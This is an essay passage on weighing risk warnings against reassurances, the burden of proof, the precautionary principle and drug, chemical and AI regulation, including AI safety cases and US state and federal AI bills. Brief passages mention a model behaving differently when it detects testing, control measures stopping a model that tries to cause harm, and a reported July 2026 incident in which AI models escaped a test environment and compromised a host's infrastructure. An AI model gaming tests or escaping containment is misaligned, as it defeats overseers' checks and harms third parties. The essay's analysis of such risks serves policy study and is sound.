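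To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity didn't pose that risk. Their verdicts were:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
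| Reducing the risk would create another one | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were American. The government set out to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, was slow to permit food irradiation, and had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it feared a crop disease that turned out milder than expected.

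Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticises an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it sometimes treated a regulator's cautious upper limit as the true risk, or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. Even a non-existent risk could count as real by these criteria, which might explain why the search found so few false alarms.

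Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but say they set out their categories so that anyone could repeat the exercise. Their standard of proof is a bigger problem, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Many baseless alarms could therefore stay among the 32 unsettled cases indefinitely. The 11 alarms on which no regulator acted also matter to a listener, who wants to know whether a warning was true as well as whether a government responded to it.

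The study concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with false reassurances. It can't support that comparison, because nobody had counted false reassurances in the same way. It does show that people looking for false alarms produced a rather weak list, which included acid rain and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

A better sample is one drawn up before the outcomes were clear. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had listed in 1977. According to a review in the magazine *Resources* of Mazur's book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agency or a campaign group. The amount of hype made no difference.

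A warning that turns out to be false can still have been worth acting on. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the country. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

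The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. That plan would have kept most of the protection against a slow outbreak, though perhaps not against a fast one.

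### MMR: the warner's hidden interest

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children, suggesting a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The vaccine's makers had an obvious reason to call it safe, but they were right. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review that compares a later scare with this one, cites a Danish study of 657,461 children that found no link between the vaccine and autism.

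It was Wakefield who had an undisclosed conflict of interest. The journalist Brian Deer found that a solicitor working on a lawsuit against the vaccine's maker had paid Wakefield hundreds of thousands of pounds, according to CIDRAP News' *Report says 1998 vaccine-autism study was fraud* (2011). Wakefield also held a patent on a new vaccine, according to *How to Improve Research Funding in Academia?*. In *Wakefield’s article linking MMR with autism was fraudulent* (2011), the *British Medical Journal* editors Godlee, Smith and Marcovitch wrote that there was clear evidence of falsified data. *The Lancet* had retracted Wakefield's paper the year before.

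In the MMR vaccine scare, parents who discounted people with a visible interest would have discounted the side that was right. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*, a study of whom parents believed about MMR, points to perceived conflicts of interest and a lack of trust in those who provide health information. Vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell sharply, and measles outbreaks followed.

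A parent could have doubted the paper without knowing about the money or the fraud. Children usually have their first MMR vaccination at about the age when parents begin to notice signs of autism, so some families would have seen one follow the other even if the vaccine was harmless. The study also over-represented families who already suspected a link. Twelve such cases were about as likely to be found whether or not the vaccine caused autism, which means their likelihood ratio was close to 1. By 2004 parents could also rely on several large studies, so the motives of Wakefield and the vaccine's makers mattered much less.

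Health agencies never stopped recommending the MMR vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner class the alarm over it as one that no regulator acted on. Their count of four genuine false alarms therefore leaves out one of the best known.

### Breast implants: cleared of one disease, linked to another

Silicone breast implants are a harder case for both sides. In the early 1990s thousands of American women sued the makers, many saying that leaking silicone had given them immune and connective tissue diseases such as lupus. Documents from Dow Corning, a leading maker, showed that its staff had worried about leaks and about how little the company had tested the implants. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted their use.

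Dow Corning had behaved badly, but in 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee found no convincing evidence that silicone implants caused diseases such as lupus. A company that has tested its product poorly has a reason to hide this even if the product is safe, because the company doesn't know whether it is. The documents that revealed Dow Corning's poor testing were good grounds for ignoring its reassurance and demanding proper studies, but they were weak evidence that silicone caused lupus.

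In 2011 the FDA identified a possible link between breast implants and another disease, a rare cancer of the immune system called anaplastic large cell lymphoma. By June 2024 it had received reports of 1,380 cases and 64 deaths worldwide, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*. At least 73% of the cases involved implants with a textured surface. In the reports that gave the timing, half the patients had had their latest implant for at least eight years when they were diagnosed. The FDA warns that these reports can't show how common the disease is, because doctors miss some cases and report others twice, and the reports don't include the total number of women with implants.

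Implant makers were apparently right about the diseases that dominated the lawsuits, but anyone who concluded from this that implants were safe in general was wrong.

### Fukushima: when precaution kills

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and several reactors melted down. The authorities evacuated the surrounding area, and by May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. The danger was real, but these precautions seem to have killed far more people than the radiation did.

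| Cause | Estimated deaths | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 130 | Projected total |
| Evacuation | 1,232 | Fukushima, by March 2015 |
| Dearer electricity | At least 1,280 | Japan's 21 largest cities, 2011–2014 |
| Campaigns to save electricity | About 7,710 a year | All Japan, 2011–2015 |

The first three figures come from a working paper by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, and electricity prices rose by up to 38%, with the largest increases mostly in regions that had relied heavily on reactors. Neidell and colleagues compared regions and found that higher prices led people to use less electricity, and that more people died in very cold weather. The chair of the UN's radiation committee said that nobody had documented any harm to residents' health that could be directly attributed to radiation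 (UN Information Service, 2021).

The last figure comes from *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023). The government asked some regions to cut summer electricity use by as much as 15%, and told households to use fans or set their air conditioners to 28°C. More people then died in hot weather, especially where the targets were higher. EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, says most of those who died were elderly. The two studies disagree about the summer, when Neidell and colleagues found no effect from prices. He and Tanaka reply that prices explain only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use. The two estimates may overlap, so we can't simply add them.

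The toll of the evacuation is also uncertain. Fukushima Prefecture had counted 2,350 indirect deaths from the disaster by February 2026, and the national count was 3,810 at the end of 2025, according to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026). Both totals include deaths that followed from the earthquake or tsunami as well as the nuclear accident.

Neidell and colleagues compare deaths from the shutdown with deaths from the accident, and conclude that the shutdown did more harm than good. They should have compared the shutdown's deaths with those from accidents it might have prevented, since the Fukushima accident had already happened. If another accident would have killed as many people as Fukushima's radiation and evacuation, about 1,360, the shutdown would have saved lives on balance only if the chance of such an accident within those four years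 was above 94%. If the chance was 1%, the accident would have had to kill 128,000 people. Their conclusion therefore holds unless a much worse accident was reasonably likely.

Japan also had other ways to be cautious. A precaution can do harm through the risks of whatever replaces the thing it stops. Kharecha and Sato (2019) estimate that Japan and Germany could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution by 2017 if they had cut coal instead of nuclear power after the accident.

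### Which past cases resemble AI?

A *reference class* is the group of past cases someone uses to estimate the chance of a new one. The choice can matter more than how far the listener discounts a reassurance. Suppose a listener starts from the 5% of harmful products in the invented table. A reassurance as informative as the sponsored medical trials would lower the probability of harm to 2.1%, and one as weak as the tobacco-funded reviews would lower it to 4.7%. If the listener starts from Mazur's 18 valid warnings out of 31, the corresponding figures are 36% and 57%. (If the makers in Mazur's cases had already denied the danger, 58% would include the effect of their denials, and the listener shouldn't adjust it again.)

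AI doesn't belong to a single class, because its possible harms differ so much.

| | How soon harm shows | Can people undo it? | Who holds the data | Does harm show while it is still small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes and asbestos | Decades | Only by protecting people not yet exposed | Makers, though doctors can count the sick | Yes, among early users |
| MMR vaccine | Weeks to a few years | Doctors can stop using it | Health services in many countries | Yes |
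| Nuclear reactors | Hours for an accident, years for cancer | Partly | Operators and inspectors | Sometimes, in minor accidents |
| AI: fraud and other everyday harms | Often days or months | Often | Companies, users and victims | Yes |
| AI: loss of human control | Unknown | Perhaps not | Mostly companies | Perhaps, in tests |

Everyday harms from AI are best compared with those from other consumer products whose makers hold much of the data. Outsiders can count fraud victims, and a false reassurance may come to light within a year or two, much faster than with asbestos. Slow effects, such as a loss of skills, may still be hard to trace to any one product.

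No set of past cases gives a usable base rate for humans losing control of AI. Products that harmed some of their users are a poor guide to a technology that might escape everyone's control. Every earlier prophecy of doom has failed, but that record is no better guide because, as with the collider, nobody would be left to record one that came true. A listener has to base the starting probability on arguments and tests about AI itself.

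This danger is most like that of a reactor or the collider, where people had to judge a safety case before any disaster. But the evidence for AI's safety is weaker. Physicists could point to stars that had survived similar collisions from cosmic rays, and reactor engineers have decades of minor accidents to learn from. AI developers can look for warning signs in tests, but a test is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have failed it.

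### Are AI companies like tobacco companies?

The strongest argument for comparing AI companies with the tobacco and lead industries is their control of the evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant data and choose which results to release, and tobacco companies showed how long an industry in that position can keep a question open. The comparison can hold even if AI executives are more honest than tobacco executives were, since Kehoe slowed research on lead while apparently believing what he said.

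Several differences weaken the comparison between AI companies and tobacco companies. By the 1960s independent scientists had shown that cigarettes kill, but nobody has shown that AI will cause a catastrophe, so anyone who calls AI companies "the new tobacco" assumes that AI is similarly dangerous, which is still in dispute. Outsiders can also test AI models themselves once the models are on sale. And while tobacco companies spent decades denying what their own research had shown, several AI companies publish warnings about their own products. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies publish reports describing dangerous abilities they have found in their models.

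Those warnings are evidence of some candour, but they may not go against the companies' interests, because a company that warns that AI could become dangerously powerful is also telling investors that AI is powerful. A company can also warn about AI in general while reassuring the public about the model it is selling. If a cigarette maker had admitted that smoking kills but called its own filtered brand safe, smokers would have had good reason to believe the admission but would still have needed someone else to test the filter.

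Leaded petrol in 1925 is a closer match to AI than cigarettes in the 1960s, because the evidence about it was still incomplete. But doctors already knew that lead was a poison, so people who heard reassurances in 1925 had a firmer reason for alarm than anyone can draw from history about AI.

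## Who should have to prove what

In 1925 Robert Kehoe and M. de M. Touart heard much the same incomplete evidence about leaded petrol. Kehoe wanted sales to continue until someone showed the petrol was harmful, while Touart wanted them stopped until someone showed it was safe. They disagreed about the burden of proof, which covers who must produce the evidence, how strong it has to be, and what people may do while they wait.

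Courts have had to be precise about who must prove what, and *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) sets out the terms courts use. The side with the *burden of persuasion* carries it for the whole trial and loses if the court is still in doubt at the end. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring forward evidence on a particular point, and it can shift between the sides. Either side has a *tactical burden* whenever it will probably lose unless it adds to its case.

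Walton and Macagno take an example from the American jurist John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in a property, B wants M not to, and M will invest only if convinced that it would be profitable. B can win without saying anything. Wigmore described A's burden as "the risk of nonpersuasion". An AI company is in A's position if it needs a regulator's permission to release a model, and in B's position if it may release the model unless the regulator is convinced that the model is dangerous. In B's position, the company may do best to say nothing.

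### How strong the proof must be

In most civil cases, the side with the burden of persuasion must show that its claim is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a few civil cases require a standard between the two.

Any such standard implies a view about which mistake is worse. If B is the benefit of going ahead and L is the loss if harm occurs, going ahead is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below B / (B + L), which is 50% if the two are equal. So a rule that keeps a product on sale until critics show that harm is more likely than not treats a false alarm and a false reassurance as equally bad. A rule that requires them to show a 95% chance of harm treats losing the benefit as 19 times as bad as suffering the harm. The ordinary person in the earlier example, whose possible loss from AI was a thousand times the possible gain,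 had a threshold of about 0.1%. If critics proved a 10% chance of catastrophe, the risk would be a hundred times what that person would accept, but both rules would still keep the product on sale.

### When the evidence is slow

Whether companies may sell a product while it is being studied can matter more than the standard of proof. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new products are harmful, and that it always takes eight years of study to identify them. If companies may sell until harm is proven, the public is exposed to 10 harmful products for eight years, or 80 product-years of harm. If companies must wait for proof of safety, the public goes without 90 harmless products for eight years, or 720 product-years of lost benefit. Both rules use the same evidence and the same standard of proof. Waiting is better only if the average harmful product does more than nine times as much damage per year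 as the average harmless product does good.

If the study took eight weeks instead, both figures would shrink about fiftyfold and the choice of rule would hardly matter. The rule also affects how long the study takes, because a company has little reason to hurry it unless sales must wait until it is finished.

The philosopher Chaïm Perelman, quoted in *Burden Of Proof* (1998), observed that legal burdens of proof favour inertia, because they keep things as they are until more is known. With AI, it isn't obvious what that would mean. It could mean letting companies continue to release new models every few months, or it could mean holding back the next model, since no one has lived with it yet.

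### Losing a case and losing an argument

People often say that the burden of proof is on whoever claims that AI is dangerous, or on whoever claims that it's safe. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected in 2007 to borrowing this idea from courts for ordinary debate. A court has to make a practical decision, so it needs a rule for what to do when the evidence falls short. People who are only discussing a question can leave their confidence at 30% or 70%, and don't have to ask whether that meets a legal threshold.

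Walton and Macagno defend a limited use of the burden of proof outside court. They say that nobody has to prove anything at the start of a discussion about what to do. Once somebody makes a proposal, the others can fairly expect that person to defend it, and the discussion turns into an attempt to persuade. Walton and Macagno also think we can't judge whether an argument is relevant, or whether it wrongly treats ignorance as proof, without knowing what each side set out to show.

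Both positions seem right about different things. Anyone who proposes to release or ban a model owes the rest of us reasons. But saying that the risk is 0% is as much a claim as saying that it is 20%, and neither wins because the other can't be proved. Bodlović (2020) separates *practical* presumptions from *cognitive* ones and argues that they involve different kinds of burden. The presumption of innocence is practical. It stops the state from jailing a defendant whose guilt is unproved, but it doesn't oblige the neighbours to believe that he is innocent. Similarly, a company may be legally free to sell a model because no regulator has proved it dangerous, but that lack of proof is evidence of safety only if the regulator looked hard for danger and would probably have found it.

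### Consent to risk

One argument for putting the burden of proof on people who create a risk starts from the rights of the people exposed to it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a presumptive right not to have others expose them to risks to their health or property. On this view, whoever wants to impose a risk owes a justification to the person exposed. Showing that a technology's total benefits exceed its total harms is not enough when that person bears the harm and somebody else gets the benefit.

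Every innovation imposes some risk, so a strict right not to be exposed to risk by others would forbid almost everything. A driver endangers pedestrians and could never get consent from all of them. Hansson accepts this and allows people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians put up with other people's cars partly because they can also drive or catch a bus.

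AI fits this exception better for some people than for others. A patient whose tumour an AI system helps to find gets something in return for the risk. Someone who loses a job to AI, and would also die in any catastrophe it caused, may get much less. A developer can reply that cheap medicine and faster growth will eventually reach that person too. The developer may be right, but on Hansson's view has to show it, and forecasts of AI's benefits are no more reliable than forecasts of its dangers. The argument from consent is less useful for deciding how strong the proof must be, because the justification a person is owed can fall short of certainty.

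### Whoever holds the information

Another argument, a practical one, is that the developer can test the model more cheaply than anyone else and already has most of the data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, conceded in September 2026 that however long its risk reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). If critics have the burden of proof, they must build their case from whatever the company chose to include.

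A company in that position may also prefer not to know whether its product is safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later be used against them in court. When a company has to prove safety, a lack of safety research counts against it, so it has a reason to do the research.

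Nobody can prove a thing absolutely safe, as the usual objection goes, but few rules require that, and statistics can measure how much a clean record shows. If each trial has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 clean trials are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and below one in a million about three million. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on every launch would still have had a 5% chance of completing those nine.

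Testing alone can support a claim that a failure is uncommon, but not that it is as rare as one in a million. The trials must also resemble real use, because a model that behaves differently when it detects testing could pass any number of tests and still fail in use. A rule that demands more certainty than any test can give is effectively a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

The argument from information is a good reason to make developers produce the evidence but a poor reason to let them judge it, a limit its supporters tend to overlook. A company that has to meet a burden of proof has a strong incentive to select the evidence that helps it. In June 2026 Amodei complained that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. If so, they will struggle to assess a company's submission, but they would struggle even more to prove harm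 without one.

### Unequal errors, and the victims of delay

The remaining argument is that the stakes are unequal. If false reassurance could do a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, the rule should allow many false alarms to avoid one false reassurance. A regulator can also end a mistaken delay but can't undo a catastrophe.

But delay can kill people too, as Japan's nuclear shutdown did, and ending the delay doesn't bring them back. For a dying patient, waiting can be the worse mistake, because an untested drug may be the only chance of survival. This argument therefore puts the burden of proof on whichever side could do more damage by being wrong, which isn't always the side that creates the risk. For some uses of AI, such as reading scans in a country with few doctors, the burden could fall on the side asking for delay.

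### The precautionary principle

Arguments about who must prove what often turn into arguments about the *precautionary principle*, which has no single wording. The mildest well-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't shift the burden of proof. A stronger version, which scientists and campaigners drew up at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, calls for precautions once an activity raises threats of harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 is stricter still, saying that activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not proceed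 where their potential harms are not fully understood.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. It forbids nuclear power, replacing nuclear power with coal, and going without electricity, because all three pose risks. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of these dangers and overlook the rest.

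Stephen Gardiner's reply, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), is to restrict the principle to cases where it gives a clear answer. Gardiner, a philosopher, borrows from John Rawls the conditions under which it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
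- The other options could end in something they can't accept.

Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which rules out the stranger's threats of magic. Some people's views of AI meet all the conditions. For example, a comfortable 30-year-old may care little about becoming much richer and a great deal about not dying. A 75-year-old with heart disease who cares enormously about the possible gains doesn't meet the second condition, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to that person.

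Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers Sunstein more directly. A version of the principle must specify how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. Steel requires *consistency*, so the same version must not also recommend against the precaution, and *efficiency*, so a cheaper precaution is better if it works as well. For example, a version that recommends closing a reactor on slight evidence of a catastrophe is inconsistent if there is also slight evidence that the closure would cause one, because it would then recommend keeping the reactor open too.

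Steel's test makes it hard to justify stopping AI development indefinitely on speculative grounds. If a scientifically plausible way for AI to kill billions is enough to justify the halt, opponents can describe a plausible way for the halt to kill billions, for example by leaving people without cures or defences that AI would have provided. A few weeks of outside testing before release is much easier to justify, because it is hard to describe a plausible catastrophe that such a delay would cause, and the benefits arrive only slightly later. Sunstein's objection applies to a principle that considers only one side's dangers, but a rule that applies the same evidence standard to both sides can still support a good deal of caution.

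### How drug and chemical laws assign the burden

Governments have tried several of these arrangements for decades, so their costs are partly known.

| Rule | What a maker must do before sale | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–1962 | Submit evidence of safety | Sale goes ahead after 60 days unless the agency objects |
| US drugs since 1962 | Show safety and effectiveness | No sale |
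| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Give 90 days' notice of a new chemical | Sale goes ahead unless the agency acts |
| US chemicals since 2016 | Wait for the agency's finding on a new chemical | No sale of new chemicals, but older ones stay on the market |
| EU chemicals since 2007 | Register the chemical with safety data | No sale |

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data were inadequate. The law then allowed the drug to go on sale automatically after 60 days, so Kelsey kept asking for more data, and each incomplete reply restarted the 60 days. A less stubborn reviewer with the same evidence would have let the drug go on sale. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to thousands of babies born with malformed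 limbs.

Congress then removed the automatic approval and required companies to show in controlled studies that a drug works. The FDA reviewed some 3,400 older products and eventually judged about 1,000 of them ineffective. The law also led to fewer new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that they had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Others reply that many of the missing drugs would have been useless or near-copies, and that drug discovery was slowing anyway. The FDA has since created faster routes for drugs against serious diseases, partly under pressure from people with AIDS, and it accepts weaker evidence on these routes when delay is likely to kill.

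The US chemicals law of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator and left some 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to find without tests. To restrict a chemical, the agency also had to choose the least burdensome adequate measure. It probably couldn't have met this burden for any chemical, since it failed to meet it even for asbestos. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and in 1991 a federal court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency hadn't properly considered milder measures.

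The 2016 reform dropped the "least burdensome" test, made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and required the agency to make a finding on each new chemical before manufacture. The EPA used the reformed law to ban chrysotile asbestos in 2024. The reform also brought delays, and the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency had usually missed its 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals.

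The European Union's "no data, no market" rule applies to old chemicals as well as new ones. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data, and larger volumes need more tests. Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the final deadline in 2018, and the European Commission put the cost at over €2 billion. Officials check only a fraction of the files in detail, and registration doesn't mean they have approved the substance. German government scientists found serious gaps in about a third of the files they examined for high-volume chemicals. The rule makes companies supply the data, but for most substances the authorities must still prove the case for a restriction.

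### Should AI law wait for evidence?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, academics led by Rishi Bommasani argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, of the investment company Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood how much AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems.

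Casper and colleagues reply that if lawmakers wait for evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, the wait can keep that evidence from appearing. Companies disclose selectively and fund much of the research. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented accident until it happens.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on the difference between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation limits how they go about it, much like a requirement to print nutrition labels. Not knowing enough about a risk can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labelling sooner, because labelling provides some of the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside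 risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's calls for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison gives listeners a reason to be wary, but honest people with good reasons also ask for more evidence. Casper and colleagues also found that the article by Bommasani's group didn't disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. That would justify checking what the article leaves out, but it has little bearing on whether committal laws need strong evidence, which readers can judge for themselves.

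The case for waiting is strongest when a law would lock in details early. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them, so rules written then might have created pointless paperwork. He cites the *Collingridge dilemma*, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is as much a reason not to wait as a reason not to act early, and it supports laws that gather information and are easy to revise.

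Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a deeper objection in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They think estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate them, and conclude that policymakers shouldn't act on them. But the same lack of data would stop anyone from showing that the risk is low, so neither side could meet a burden of proof, and whoever had set the default would win.

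Process rules also impose burdens, which Casper and colleagues treat rather lightly. They call the extra paperwork practically negligible beside AI's risks, and point out that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. Small companies have made no such promise and may not have the staff to do the work. Applying the rules only above a certain level of spending or computing power avoids much of this problem, although both are rough guides to how dangerous a system is.

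### What a safety case is

A developer who had to prove that a model was safe could present a *safety case*, as engineers in other industries do. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why the precautions are adequate, instead of completing a regulator's checklist.

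A safety case for an AI model might start from the claim that releasing it through the company's app won't materially help anyone to build a biological weapon. The developer then divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- The model isn't capable of causing the catastrophe.
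- Outside controls would stop it even if it tried.
- It is capable, but trustworthy enough not to try.
- Another AI system, itself shown to be trustworthy, judges it safe.

The first is the easiest to test, and it stops working as models improve.

A bare statement that the risk is low gives outsiders nothing to question, so they need to see the argument behind it. If the conclusion needs three independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the argument has only an 86% chance of holding. Backup barriers strengthen an argument, as backup arguments did for the collider, but only if they don't share a weakness. An outsider who sees the structure can ask whether the argument needs every claim to be true or has backups, and whether those backups are independent.

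A safety case can also reassure people without showing that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the document full of errors. It blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which meant that the people writing the safety case were documenting a conclusion they already held. A second team whose job is to find the flaws, which Kent suggested for colliders, would help with safety cases too.

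### What AI developers have to show

No American law in force in December 2026 requires an AI developer to persuade anyone that a model is safe before releasing it.

| Law or proposal | What the developer must show | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days | Nobody under this law |
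| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Nobody under this law |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Nobody under this law |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Reasonable steps against catastrophe, with proof on request | The federal government, subject to the courts |
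| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Risk assessments, outside tests and access for resident evaluators | A government agency |

The state laws put much of the burden of production on large developers and none of the burden of persuasion. In California, a company must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then follow that description, but it chooses the standard. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception protects people whose reassurance is biased but sincere, who are harder to catch than people who lie. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor brought the law close to California's. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026),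 by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's audits as the first required by any state. An auditor can at least check whether a company follows its own framework, though the company could fully comply with a weak one.

The Senate draft would go further. Developers would have a *duty of care*, meaning they must design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, Rozen reported (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The commerce secretary could also ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and send in government auditors (Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Nobody had said publicly what "reasonable" would mean, although the standard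 of proof would depend entirely on that word. As reported, a developer could release a model without permission, so the model would be released if officials were slow or unsure.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, which could leave less protection than before if the federal standard is weak. In a September letter, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to leave states free to go further and to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards (ARI, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump has suggested that existing powers are enough.

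Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes the most demanding rules of the five. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training an advanced model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check the model for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release or internal training that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

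Even this doesn't clearly put the burden of persuasion on the developer. If an agency must find the risk unacceptable before it can block a model, a model whose risk is uncertain can be released. Another of Amodei's principles does put the burden on developers of the most capable models, because an agency could block any model that passed a set level of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh's commentary on the essay, *AI* (2026), describes the two powers together as close to a "license to train". Amodei also recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

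The rules on internal use matter because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Under a law that required proof only before release, OpenAI would not have had to provide any until after the incident.

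A requirement to test can also be much weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate every advanced model before release. The center couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. American drug law had a similar deadline in 1960, but it let Frances Kelsey restart the review period.

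## Liability, insurance and other ways to put something at stake

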